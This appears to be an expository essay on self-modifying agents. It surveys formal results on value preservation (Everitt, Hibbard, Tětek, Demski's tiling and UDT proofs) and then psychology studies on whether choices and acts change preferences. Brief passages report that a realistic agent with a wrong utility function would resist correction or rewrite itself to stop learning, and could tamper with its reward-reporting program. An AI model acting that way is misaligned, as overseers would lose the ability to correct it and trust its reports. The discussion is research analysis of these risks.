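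Theorem 15 concerns two policies that are identical except that, after a certain history, they select different successors alongside the same world action. An ignorant agent values both policies equally, provided that the available policies don't depend on its past modifications. Percepts and utility depend only on world actions, and the ignorant agent expects its present policy to choose all of those, so its choice of successor doesn't affect the value it calculates. It is therefore indifferent to what it becomes and might select a successor that damages its own circuits. In the example with A and B, the ignorant agent strictly prefers the harmful change only because the change comes with an extra 0.1.

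Theorem 16 is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's argument. Suppose that an agent's first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic standard with utility function u₁, and let π_t be the policy it has at step t after any modifications it has made. Then, for any history h that the agent's own choices have led to,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the realistic value of an act, measured by u₁. However many times the agent has rewritten itself, it does as well by its original values as it would have done by keeping its original policy.

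The proof goes step by step:

1. Suppose that the policy in use at step t acts optimally by u₁. This is true at the start, because π₁ is optimal.
2. Suppose that this policy takes world action w and selects a successor that would do worse than π₁, by u₁, after some possible percept.
3. Compare this with taking the same world action w but selecting π₁. The utility of the current step is the same, and so is the probability of each percept. But π₁ does better after the percept in question and no worse after any other.
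4. Every percept has some chance of occurring, so selecting π₁ gives a higher expected value. The policy at step t was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the first step.

An optimal policy therefore never selects a worse successor. The successor is also optimal, so the same argument applies to its own choice. The theorem permits harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster. It doesn't limit how badly a later policy would act in situations that the agent's own choices rule out. It also doesn't exclude the possibility that the chess player tampers with the program that reports who has won, since tampering changes the agent's evidence and not its utility function.

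An agent of this kind has little need to precommit against its own later choices. A realistic Ulysses who could select his successors would select one that listens to the Sirens and keeps sailing. The constant discount factor γ matters here because it reduces the value of each further step by the same proportion. Strotz's consumer doesn't discount in this way, so he may need to precommit even if nothing else about him changes.

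Keeping one's values can also be undesirable. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designer gives it the wrong utility function. If the designer intends the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. A realistic agent could not be one of Callard's aspirants, because an aspirant lets a later self's values correct her present ones.

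### Hibbard's result and its conditions

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) gives an earlier proof of the same kind, for an agent that also selects a world action and a next policy together. A strictly better policy would have to be strictly better after some percept, but the agent's policy already picks the best available pair after every percept, so no strictly better policy exists. The agent therefore never changes its policy, utility function or discount factor.

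Hibbard's agent modifies itself only when doing so is a strict improvement. He defends this rule by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain. Everitt and colleagues object that his result depends largely on the rule. Without it, Hibbard's proof shows only that staying the same is one of the best options, and an agent might choose another option that is equally good. Theorem 16 doesn't need the rule, because every option that ties for best by the realistic standard is harmless as judged by u₁.

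Hibbard also requires that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program. This condition excludes many of the cases that make precommitment interesting, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver can read the traveller's intentions, and Ulysses and the Sirens, where the song can change what Ulysses wants.

Everitt and colleagues exclude the driver by assuming that percepts don't depend on p. Without that assumption, a realistic agent may have good reason to change its values. MacIntosh's leader is realistic in their sense because he judges by his present values and foresees what his successor would do. He still makes himself want to retaliate, because the enemy can read the change. Omohundro's argument is sound when nobody else can see the agent's character, but much weaker when that character affects how others treat the agent.

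Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), lists the assumptions behind his proof. The agent must maximise expected utility exactly and evaluate its acts by working forward through its own future policies. It can't choose at random, and it can interact with the environment only through its observations and actions. Hibbard thinks no agent in the physical world will meet all these assumptions. Its computing power is limited, so it can only approximate the best choice, and he finds it hard to imagine a proof that the world can't alter it except through its observations and actions. He recommends spending heavily on defending the agent, and estimating the probability that it will depart from its designers' intentions instead of trying to prove that it won't.

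Hibbard also discusses a way for an agent's values to appear to change while its utility function stays the same. The researcher Daniel Dewey proposed giving an agent several candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability given the history so far:

u′(h) = Σ P(u | h) · u(h).

As evidence comes in, the weights shift and the agent behaves as if it had new values. But u′ is a single function of the history, so a proof about fixed utility functions can cover it. This describes the nobleman who changed his mind because of new evidence, but not the one who stopped caring.

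### When the old policy is not on offer

The comparison in the proof of Theorem 16 works only if the agent can take the same world action and keep its old policy. If every act changes the agent, it can't do both. For example, if breaking a promise makes someone less honest, they can't choose to break it and stay as honest as before.

Everitt and colleagues regard unlimited self-modification as the cautious assumption. They reason that if an agent that can change itself in any way chooses not to, an agent with less power over itself will be safe too. This holds for an agent with fewer ways to change, provided it can still stay the same. They don't state this condition, but it follows from the step in their proof that replaces the new policy with the old one.

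In the example with A and B, the missing option would be to take B's world action and keep the old values. It would be worth the 8.1 that the ignorant agent expected, slightly more than A's 8. Without that option, the realistic agent chooses A and keeps its values. The agent with two promises was in the same position, because it couldn't break the harder promise and still care as much about keeping its word. In both cases the agent loses something, but at least one act leaves it unchanged.

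An agent with such an act may also accept a change for the worse. Suppose that act D earns 1 now and leaves a successor that will earn 0.79 a step by the agent's original values, after allowing for everything that later successors do. D is worth 1 + 0.9 × 7.9 = 8.11, compared with 8 for A, so the realistic agent takes it. From the next step on, its successor is worth 7.9 by the original values, whereas the original agent would have been worth 8. The equation in Theorem 16 therefore fails, even though the agent foresaw everything and chose correctly. If the agent could have combined D's world action with its old policy, it would have done so for a total of 8.2, and the equation would have held.

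The agent does worse if every act changes it. Suppose that, whatever it does, its successors' earnings by the original standard start at 0.8 and fall by 10% at each step. The total is then 0.8/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 4.2 instead of 8. Ten steps later, the successor earns only 0.28 a step. Foreseeing the decline doesn't stop it, but may help the agent choose a slower one. If its first act could commit it to a way of life that eroded its values more slowly, so that earnings started at 0.7 but fell by only 5% a step, the total would be about 4.8, and the realistic agent would accept the lower starting amount.

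Slow drift lowers the total much less. At 1% a step, the agent gets about 7.3, or 92% of what it would have earned without drift. But after a hundred steps, its successor earns only 0.29 a step. An agent that drifts slowly can therefore be reliable about commitments that fall due soon and unreliable about distant ones, even though the drift only slightly lowers its own discounted total.

How far Theorem 16 applies depends on how the agent is built. A program has the option that the proof assumes if it stores its utility function where its other operations can't access it. Alkjash objected to the idea of "write access" on the grounds that a brain has no such place.

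### Small errors and distant losses

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the free choice of successors but give up the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. They consider four kinds of imperfection:

- An *ε-optimizer* sometimes chooses worse acts than it could, but the expected value it loses is never more than ε.
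- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε at any step.
- An *ε-ignorant* agent has beliefs in which the probabilities of the next percept are wrong by up to ε. (It isn't the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues describe, since it does foresee what its successors will do.)
- An *impatient* agent has a discount factor that is too low.

Only imperfect optimisation gets worse through self-modification. If an agent is an ε-optimizer when it starts, the expected loss from step t onwards, as measured at step t, can be as high as

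min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

An agent at step 1 discounts a loss of δ at step t to γ^(t−1) · δ. It can overlook the loss and still count as an ε-optimizer as long as this discounted value is no more than ε. The loss can therefore be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t, up to a limit of all the utility available.

Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact by describing a chain of policies, each of which selects the next. The early policies take an act worth 1, and the later ones take an act worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent can act perfectly for 44 steps and earn nothing after that. Measured from step 1, the lost utility is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error, but by step 45 the agent has lost all the utility it could still have earned. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99 and the same ε, can't fail this completely until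 after step 688.

Suppose this agent has made a promise due at step 45. The recipient may care about it as much on that day as on the first, but the agent gives it almost no weight when choosing its first successor. Tětek and colleagues similarly argue that the deterioration needn't worry designers who really do care less about the distant future, but is a serious problem for those who introduced discounting only to make the calculations manageable.

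Gandhi's slide into violence is a different kind of failure. If the pills came in quick succession, an ε-optimizer with a small ε would foresee the danger and refuse the first one. It might accept the first pill if the worst of the slide were far enough in the future.

A fixed policy could follow the same pattern as the chain, since "act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards" is a valid rule. The comparison with agents that can't modify themselves depends on requiring those agents to stay within ε after every history. For a self-modifying agent, the guarantee covers only its starting point, and the harm arises because each new version can have a lower standard than the one before.

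The bound also limits only the average loss, so it allows a large loss in an unlikely case. In an example adapted from Tětek and colleagues, an agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 has a 1% chance of seeing a certain signal. It may select a successor that behaves perfectly if the signal doesn't appear, but loses all the utility from the next step on, which is worth 9, if it does. The expected loss is only 0.09. The agent may therefore select a successor that neglects commitments meant for emergencies, such as a threat to retaliate.

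The other three imperfections don't grow. A misaligned agent that optimises perfectly loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), and the limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. Say that one act is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent scores both at 0.99. It may take the worse act forever and lose 0.02 a step, for a total of 0.2 when γ is 0.9. It won't select a successor whose values are further off, because it would judge that successor worse by its own slightly mistaken values. Theorem 16 applies to whatever utility function the agent has, so the agent preserves a small error in that function along with everything else. The losses from mistaken beliefs and impatience stay bounded for the same reason. If an agent has several imperfections, the exponential growth returns if one of them is imperfect optimisation.

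Tětek and colleagues obtain a version of Theorem 16 by setting ε to 0. They say this version holds only "almost surely", meaning that it can fail on histories with zero probability. But Everitt and colleagues assume a finite set of percepts, each of which always has some chance of occurring, so no finite sequence of percepts has zero probability and the exception doesn't arise.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an imperfect agent need not do this badly. Their model has no human operators who could notice the decline and correct it. It also treats every error up to ε as equally possible, although large errors might be rare in practice.

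The model also doesn't assume that the agent knows how error-prone it is. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that could reason about this accurately would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their present model, the knowledge might not help, because the agent would be prone to the same errors when reasoning about them. Demski and co-authors have proved theorems about the related question of when an agent can trust its future decisions.

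## Proofs about agents that trust their later decisions

The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues knows exactly what each possible successor would do. Real agents seldom know this much. Someone who resolves to treat people fairly next year can't foresee every situation she will meet, let alone what she will decide in each. If she trusts her later decisions, it is because of what she knows about how she makes them.

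In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove that this kind of reliance can be justified. They call the agent at the time of a single decision an agent-moment. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones with respect to modifications that could destroy those properties. The definition of trust applies to any two agent-moments, so the proofs don't need a criterion for when two moments belong to the same agent.

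Whether an agent trusts its later self in this sense depends on which modifications are available. Ulysses doesn't trust his later self to hear the Sirens, because he would make that self indifferent to them if he could. If he could only make his later self seasick, he would leave him unchanged and so count as trusting him, even while expecting him to wreck the ship.

An agent that trusts its later self with respect to every change it could make has no use for precommitments. A CDT traveller in the desert would modify his later self at the cash machine, whereas a UDT traveller should have no reason to. As far as Demski and colleagues knew, nobody had published a proof that UDT agents trust their later selves in this way.

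### The Löbian obstacle

Earlier researchers tried to establish trust by logical proof. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only after proving that it meets some standard, such as safety. Suppose such an agent reasons in a formal system T and is considering a successor that also reasons in T. It can't check every action the successor might take, so it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe really is safe.

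Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system T from proving this guarantee about itself. Whenever T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", it also proves S. If T could prove this conditional for every S, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the one before.

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) illustrates the obstacle with a program that is either offered chocolate or shown another program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program and all its successors to take the chocolate. Payor's first program takes it, and accepts a successor only after proving that every later program in the chain will take it too. If its proofs are sound, the commitment survives any number of replacements. But the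 program can't prove that its own proofs are sound, so it rejects an exact copy of itself.

Payor's solution changes what the program has to prove. A program now counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. The copy passes this test because it never accepts a successor without a proof. Payor calls the solution brittle. For example, the revised program rejects a successor that looks only for a proof that a proof of goodness exists.

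Probabilistic reasoning may avoid the obstacle altogether. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for it, but he didn't prove that probabilistic agents tile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reasoning as avoiding the obstacle only partly. It also notes a separate difficulty, Rice's theorem, which implies that no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program improves it.

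### Self-modifying acts and their twins

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility. Some acts are self-modifying, meaning they fix how the agent responds to certain other observations, whatever its policy was before.

Every self-modifying act has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so without any observer noticing.

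A policy's *effective policy* replaces each self-modifying act with its twin and directly includes the changes that act would have made. Suppose the traveller plans to rewire himself in the desert so that he will pay, and would otherwise keep the money. His effective policy is to pretend to rewire himself and then pay. An outside observer would see the same behaviour under either policy. Demski and colleagues assume that every policy has exactly one effective policy, an assumption that excludes self-modifications that form a loop or only sometimes work.

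They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for running on one kind of processor instead of another. Without such an assumption there could be no tiling theorem, because agents could lose utility simply for staying the same.

Parfit's driver is fair if she cares only whether the traveller will pay. The mother who offered an agent a free lunch for making itself repulsed by meat is unfair, because she rewards the change of feeling and would give no lunch to an agent that had merely resolved never to eat meat again.

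### Counterfactual mugging and UDT 1.1

Demski and colleagues use counterfactual mugging with smaller stakes. The predictor, called Omega, asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have handed over the $10. A policy of paying is worth

½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45

on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. A CDT or EDT agent refuses once it has seen heads, so before the flip it would like to modify the agent-moment that will see them.

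Suppose the agent has a free opportunity before the flip to rewire itself so that it will pay on heads. It then has four possible policies:

| Before the flip | Policy on heads | What it does on heads | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves itself alone | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Leaves itself alone | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Rewires itself | Pay | Pays | $45 |
| Rewires itself | Refuse | Pays | $45 |

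Rewiring helps only an agent that would otherwise refuse. UDT 1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that selects a whole policy at once, can select the first row and get $45 without changing itself. If rewiring cost $1 in solder, pretending to rewire would cost the same, and the first row would be the best.

Theorem 1 generalises this. In a fair world, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy, because the agent could instead choose the corresponding effective policy, which involves no self-modification and is worth exactly as much.

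Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so no agent-moment has to trust another. They also don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that works out its response to every possible observation in advance. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which says that a theory of tiling must allow for agents that can't predict their later acts and have to rely on more abstract knowledge of how they will choose.

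### Trust when the agent makes one decision at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, comes closer to this. On receiving an observation o, the agent chooses the act a that maximises

E(u | my policy responds to o with a),

where u is its utility and E is the expected value according to the agent's original probabilities. It remains uncertain about how it will respond to other observations.

The paper gives several examples of the poor coordination that can result. In one, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, learns that it is in the second round, and presses again. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. Suppose it believes that it will press green in the other round with probability q, whatever it does in this one. The expected value of pressing green is then $10q and that of pressing red is $5(1 − q), so it presses red if q is below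 1/3. If it could press green in the first round and also force itself to press green in the second, it would strictly prefer to, because that guarantees $10.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own act in the same situation. An agent that presses red twice violates this assumption, because pressing green twice would be better overall but neither green press looks better by itself. With this assumption and a fair world, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to having the agent believe that its own decisions are good.

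Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion from five assumptions that require the agent to reason about how it decides:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying act changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response isn't itself self-modifying.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying act is worth the same as its twin would be if the agent were already going to give the new response.
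- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: take the best pair of responses to two observations. If the agent supposes only that its second response will be the one from the best pair, whatever that is, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair would.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best for the second observation alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
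- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends, though it may not know what that is.

In counterfactual mugging, the proof would go as follows for an agent that is considering whether to rewire itself before the flip:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, rewiring itself to pay is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself, supposing that it will pay anyway.
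2. This can't be worth more than the best combination of a non-modifying act now and some response to heads.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least this much from its best non-modifying act now if it supposes that it will later give the response from the best combination.
4. By Action Coordination, that response is the one UDT 1.0 recommends on heads.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to follow that recommendation, so the supposition makes no difference. Its best non-modifying act is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring.

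The agent can accept this argument without having worked out how it will respond to heads.

### What the theorems leave unsolved

Demski and colleagues present these results as mathematical sketches. They describe the limits on self-modification in Theorem 3 as severe and expect that others can relax them, but not completely. In particular, an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good one, because at any finite time it won't have seen all the consequences. A person who gives up lying for good can see how the first year goes, but the change will always affect some situations that are still to come.

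They also consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and assuming this nearly violates the Vingean Principle. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and co-authors have proposed a consistent way to do this, but no real computer could carry it out.

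For an agent with limited computing power, the original probabilities are a further problem. UDT relies on them, but before the agent has had time to think they may be almost arbitrary. Demski and colleagues would like such an agent to use what it works out later whenever that is advantageous, and they illustrate the idea with a biased coin. Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips before the real one. If Omega's payment on tails depends on what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice flips, the agent should use them to estimate the probability of heads, h. Paying is then worthwhile if

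100(1 − h) > 10h,

which means that h must be less than 10/11. If Omega's payment depends instead on how often the agent would pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips and pay. A UDT agent's commitments can therefore respond to new information, but only to the extent that the other party's predictions do.

A later working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to weaken the assumption about joint choices. If the agent's expectation falls at most ε short of what the assumption requires, a self-modifying act can look at most ε better than the best non-modifying act. The note argues that, under some further conditions, the average error tends to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds.

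Even if the note's proofs are correct, the guarantee covers one decision at a time, so it doesn't obviously stop small losses from building up across many successors, as Tětek and colleagues described. An average over many rounds also gives little assurance to someone owed a single promise. The note keeps the twins and the limit of one changed response per act.

### What if every act modifies the agent?

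*Understanding Trust* doesn't discuss alkjash's claim that every act changes the agent who performs it, so we have to infer how the claim bears on the theorems from their assumptions.

All three theorems depend on the twins. A robot may be able to fake using a soldering iron, but a person can't do something that looks from the outside like going to the gym every day for a year and yet leaves their habits unchanged. If every act modifies the agent, neither twins nor effective policies exist, so the theorems don't apply, though this doesn't make them false.

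A variation on counterfactual mugging shows what such an agent loses. On the way to meet Omega, the agent buys something at a market. Haggling would save it $5 but put it in a frame of mind in which it would refuse to pay Omega on heads. If it pays the asking price, it will stay generous enough to pay Omega. Haggling is worth $5 + $0 = $5 and paying the asking price is worth $0 + $45 = $45, so the agent pays the asking price. Haggling without losing its generosity would be worth $50, but that option isn't available. The agent doesn't trust the agent-moment that haggling would produce to pay Omega, so it would pay up to $5 for a device that let it haggle and still forced it to pay Omega.

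Limited Self-Modification also fits people poorly. Someone who becomes less reluctant to lie will respond differently in many situations, including some where they make further choices about what kind of person to be. Theorem 3 excludes both changes this broad and changes that lead to further changes. The requirement that self-modifications always work is unrealistic too, since nobody knows exactly how a month of small lies will change them.

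The theorems also use a single utility function throughout. Under Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that its later decisions will maximise the same function from the same original probabilities. Parfit's young nobleman signed his document because he had no such certainty. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) also includes a result in which an agent does worse by its true objective, even though its goals never change, when it improves itself according to a proxy measure.

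Demski and colleagues count any persistent internal state as part of the observation. If drift is a change in memory, as a defender of fixed source code might argue, then haggling would leave the policy unchanged and the theorems would apply again. A UDT agent's policy would include "when feeling stingy, pay Omega anyway", and the agent would haggle, pay on heads and get the full $50.

This works if stinginess is only a feeling that the agent can notice and set aside, but not if the agent has come to care more about keeping its $10 than about what it would have received on tails. The theorems don't cover such a change of values. Calling the new values an observation assumes that the agent still decides by its old ones.

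### Should an agent freeze its values?

An agent's values can shift just because it learns where it is. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai imagines an agent that starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation, so it gradually becomes selfish, even though nobody gave it a description of itself to care about.

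Such an agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because once it has seen heads it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen tails. A commenter on Dai's post gives a simpler example of a selfish agent that doesn't trust its later self. The agent is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, if the agent thinks it is equally likely to become either copy, it expects 1 unit from the generous choice and ½ unit from the selfish one. But the copy that chooses will take the 1 unit for itself, so the agent would like to modify itself beforehand.

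Dai expects an AI with shifting values to freeze them by replacing itself with an agent that has a permanent copy of the values it holds at that moment. The new agent has a single utility function, as the tiling theorems require. But the theorems don't determine which values the AI should freeze, or when. In the copying example, the copy that gets to choose will be generous if the agent froze its values before the copying, but will stay selfish if it froze them after becoming selfish. Gandhi had the same difficulty deciding when to stop taking pills.

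In Dai's view, people have other options because they can ask whether their way of making decisions is right, not just judge it by its own standards. Someone might decide that letting her values shift was a mistake and try to restore them to an earlier state. If she restored the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Or she might keep her shifting values and accept the inconsistency because she doesn't want to make decisions in a way that feels alien to her. Dai draws no conclusion about which she should do.

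## Studies of people: does acting change values, and do commitments hold?

How well the theorems describe people depends partly on how much people's acts change what they want. Treating their values as fixed does little harm if the changes are small, but anyone making a promise should allow for large ones. Psychologists and economists have measured some of these changes in experiments.

In these experiments, researchers ask people how much they like something or whether they support a proposal, or they record what people do. None of the experiments measures a person's utility function.

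### Brehm's free-choice experiment

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. Participants rate or rank a set of goods, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to move up and the rejected one down. Psychologists call the sum of these two movements the spread.

They usually explain the spread by cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger's theory that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts or act against their attitudes, and adjust their attitudes to relieve the discomfort. Someone who has turned down a good painting can feel better by deciding that it wasn't so good. If the theory is right, even a minor choice slightly changes the preferences that led to it.

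Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the experiment can produce a spread even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman always likes one print at 7 out of 10 and another at 5, but carelessly rates both a 6 the first time. The experimenter wants her to face a difficult choice, so he offers her these two, and she picks the one she likes better. The second time, she rates them accurately. The chosen print has risen by 1 and the rejected print has fallen by 1, so the spread is 2.

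If she had always preferred the other print, she would have chosen that one and the spread would still have been 2. These errors don't cancel out across participants, because the experimenter uses each person's choice to decide which movements count as positive.

Adding a control group that rates everything twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. About a quarter of participants choose the item they originally rated lower, and researchers usually exclude them when comparing the two groups. They can't exclude the same sort of people from the control group, because nobody in it made a choice.

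Chen and Risen tested their argument by varying when students made a choice. Students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half chose before the second ranking, as in Brehm's design, and half chose after it. Students in the second group didn't know the choice was coming, so it could not have affected their rankings.

| Experiment | Students | Spread if they chose before re-ranking | Spread if they chose after re-ranking |
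|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve choices, with one chosen poster as a prize | 80 | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Two choices, with both chosen posters promised | 100 | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

Both groups showed a clear spread in both experiments. In the first, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, the students who had already chosen showed a full place more spread, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

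In the first experiment, 28 students chose their seventh-ranked print over their ninth-ranked one before re-ranking, and the two prints moved apart by 1.36 places. Among all 40 students who re-ranked the prints before choosing, the two moved about 0.1 of a place closer together. The difference is statistically significant only because the first group leaves out everyone who chose the ninth-ranked print, but the usual analysis would have counted it as a success for dissonance theory.

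Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that stable preferences produce a spread. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although part of it can be saved. The experimental result doesn't depend on the theorem, since the students who hadn't yet chosen also showed a spread.

### What remains after the correction

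Researchers have since repeated the free-choice experiment with designs that avoid the flaw. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that journals had inflated the figure by publishing only positive results. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who has just made a choice shifts further than about 66% of people in the comparison condition.

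So choosing seems to change how much people say they like things, though perhaps not in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences* (2021) reports a large online experiment on choices involving risk, in which the researchers registered their plan in advance and gave participants a financial reason to choose carefully. The experiment found no support for the idea that merely choosing an option makes people prefer it.

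It is less clear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, describes two early experiments with conflicting results. In one, ratings of books spread apart immediately and stayed that way for the half hour tested. In the other, ratings of jobs didn't change at first. After four minutes people liked the rejected job more and the chosen one less, after 15 minutes the pattern had reversed, and after 90 minutes there was no effect. Both experiments predate Chen and Risen's correction. In a later experiment that controlled for existing preferences, people chose between holiday destinations, and a shift was still present two and a half to three years later. Few other studies have followed people for close to that long.

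All these experiments measure how much people say they like particular things. A woman who likes a Monet slightly more after choosing it hasn't changed her mind about whether beauty matters, let alone whether honesty or other people's welfare does. An agent's ranking of two similar options can change while the standard it uses to rank them stays the same.

Such a shift would often help a commitment. Someone who picks one savings plan over another may come to like the chosen plan more, and so be more willing to stick with it. But the same process could reinforce a lapse. If a person breaks a promise in order to go to a party, and then persuades himself that the party was worth it, he may find the next promise easier to break.

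### Arguing for a view one rejects

Another classic design, the induced-compliance experiment, comes closer to testing values because it asks people to act against their own opinions. Participants write an essay supporting a policy they oppose, then say what they think of the policy. According to dissonance theory, people who feel they wrote the essay freely should move towards the policy, while those who were told to write it can blame the experimenter and keep their opinion.

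This design largely avoids Chen and Risen's problem as long as nearly everyone agrees to write, because we then learn little about people from the fact that they agreed. But many of the best-known studies were very small. Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper's 1983 experiment had only ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, several times the typical effect in social psychology.

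Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment, with some improvements, at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed data from 3,822. In most places the policy was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the policy after the experimenter reminded them that doing so was up to them. A second group was told to write such arguments. A third group, also reminded that they could refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. All three groups had five minutes for their task.

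Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.50 on a 9-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those who were told to write. But the reminder made no difference to their opinions. Support for the policy, also on a 9-point scale, averaged 2.60 with the reminder and 2.66 without it, a difference of −0.03 standard deviations. The results varied between laboratories no more than chance would explain.

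Writing the arguments did shift students' opinions. Most of the laboratories had also asked students for their opinion at least a week earlier. Support for higher fees rose by 1.00 point among students who argued for them freely and by 0.97 among those who were required to. It rose by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else, perhaps partly because students who start near the bottom of a scale have little room to move down. The difference between the free group and the neutral-topic group was 0.31 standard deviations, or about half a point. Even after arguing for higher fees, the average student strongly opposed them.

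Vaidis and colleagues consider two explanations for this. The students may have felt the inconsistency between their essay and their opinion and changed their opinion to reduce it, or they may have been persuaded by the arguments they thought up. Students who argued for the policy did report more discomfort and conflict than those who had the neutral topic. But those who reported the most were less favourable to the policy afterwards, which one would not expect if discomfort had driven the change.

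The failed half of the replication matters as much to alkjash's argument as the successful half. Alkjash holds that every *voluntary* decision wears away a person's reluctance to repeat it, but in the replication the act changed people by the same small amount whether or not they felt free to refuse. A lawyer who argues for clients she despises because her firm assigns them to her may be no safer from the effect than one who seeks them out.

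The experiment measured opinions within minutes of the writing, so it can't show whether the change lasted until the next day. Five minutes of typing also can't represent everything people do against their convictions. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where the acts are far more demanding. But in those settings, the effect of the act is harder to separate from everything else that happens to the person.

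### Habits and paid exercise

The evidence for alkjash's view is better for habits, which are changes in disposition. In a 2010 study, Phillippa Lally and her co-authors asked 96 volunteers to choose something to eat, drink or do every day for 12 weeks in the same situation, such as after breakfast. Each day they recorded whether they had done it and how automatic it felt.

For participants whose records fitted a smooth curve, automaticity rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The median time to get within 5% of the plateau was 66 days, but individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days. The longest estimates extend the curve well beyond the study's 84 days. Missing a single day made no material difference.

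This is closer to a habit that gets easier by a fixed percentage each time than to the equal steps of alkjash's Ten Percent Shift. It also suggests that one missed session does little harm by itself, whatever the person may conclude from it. But the volunteers chose their own habits and reported their own results. They rated how automatic the behaviour felt, which doesn't show whether they had come to value it more.

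Paying people to exercise is a tougher test, because they need some reason to continue once the money stops. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor ran a four-week programme that paid employees of a Fortune 500 company to use its gym. An employee who went three times a week would have made a tenth visit before the programme ended. Yet payment alone had only modest long-run effects.

The results were better when the researchers also offered employees a contract at the end of the programme that let them stake their own money on continuing to go to the gym. That group was still going more often several years later. The contract was optional and ran for only a limited time, so most of the lasting difference arose when no penalty was in force. This is a longer record of behaviour than most experiments in this field provide, but attendance doesn't show whether the employees had come to enjoy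 exercise, come to care more about their health or just fallen into a routine.

The wider evidence on exercise is less encouraging. A 2023 meta-analysis by Berkemeyer and colleagues found that programmes using behavioural economics to encourage exercise had a small effect while they were running, but none that lasted until follow-up. For many people, repeating an act for a few weeks isn't enough to keep them doing it.

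### Contracts that charge for failure

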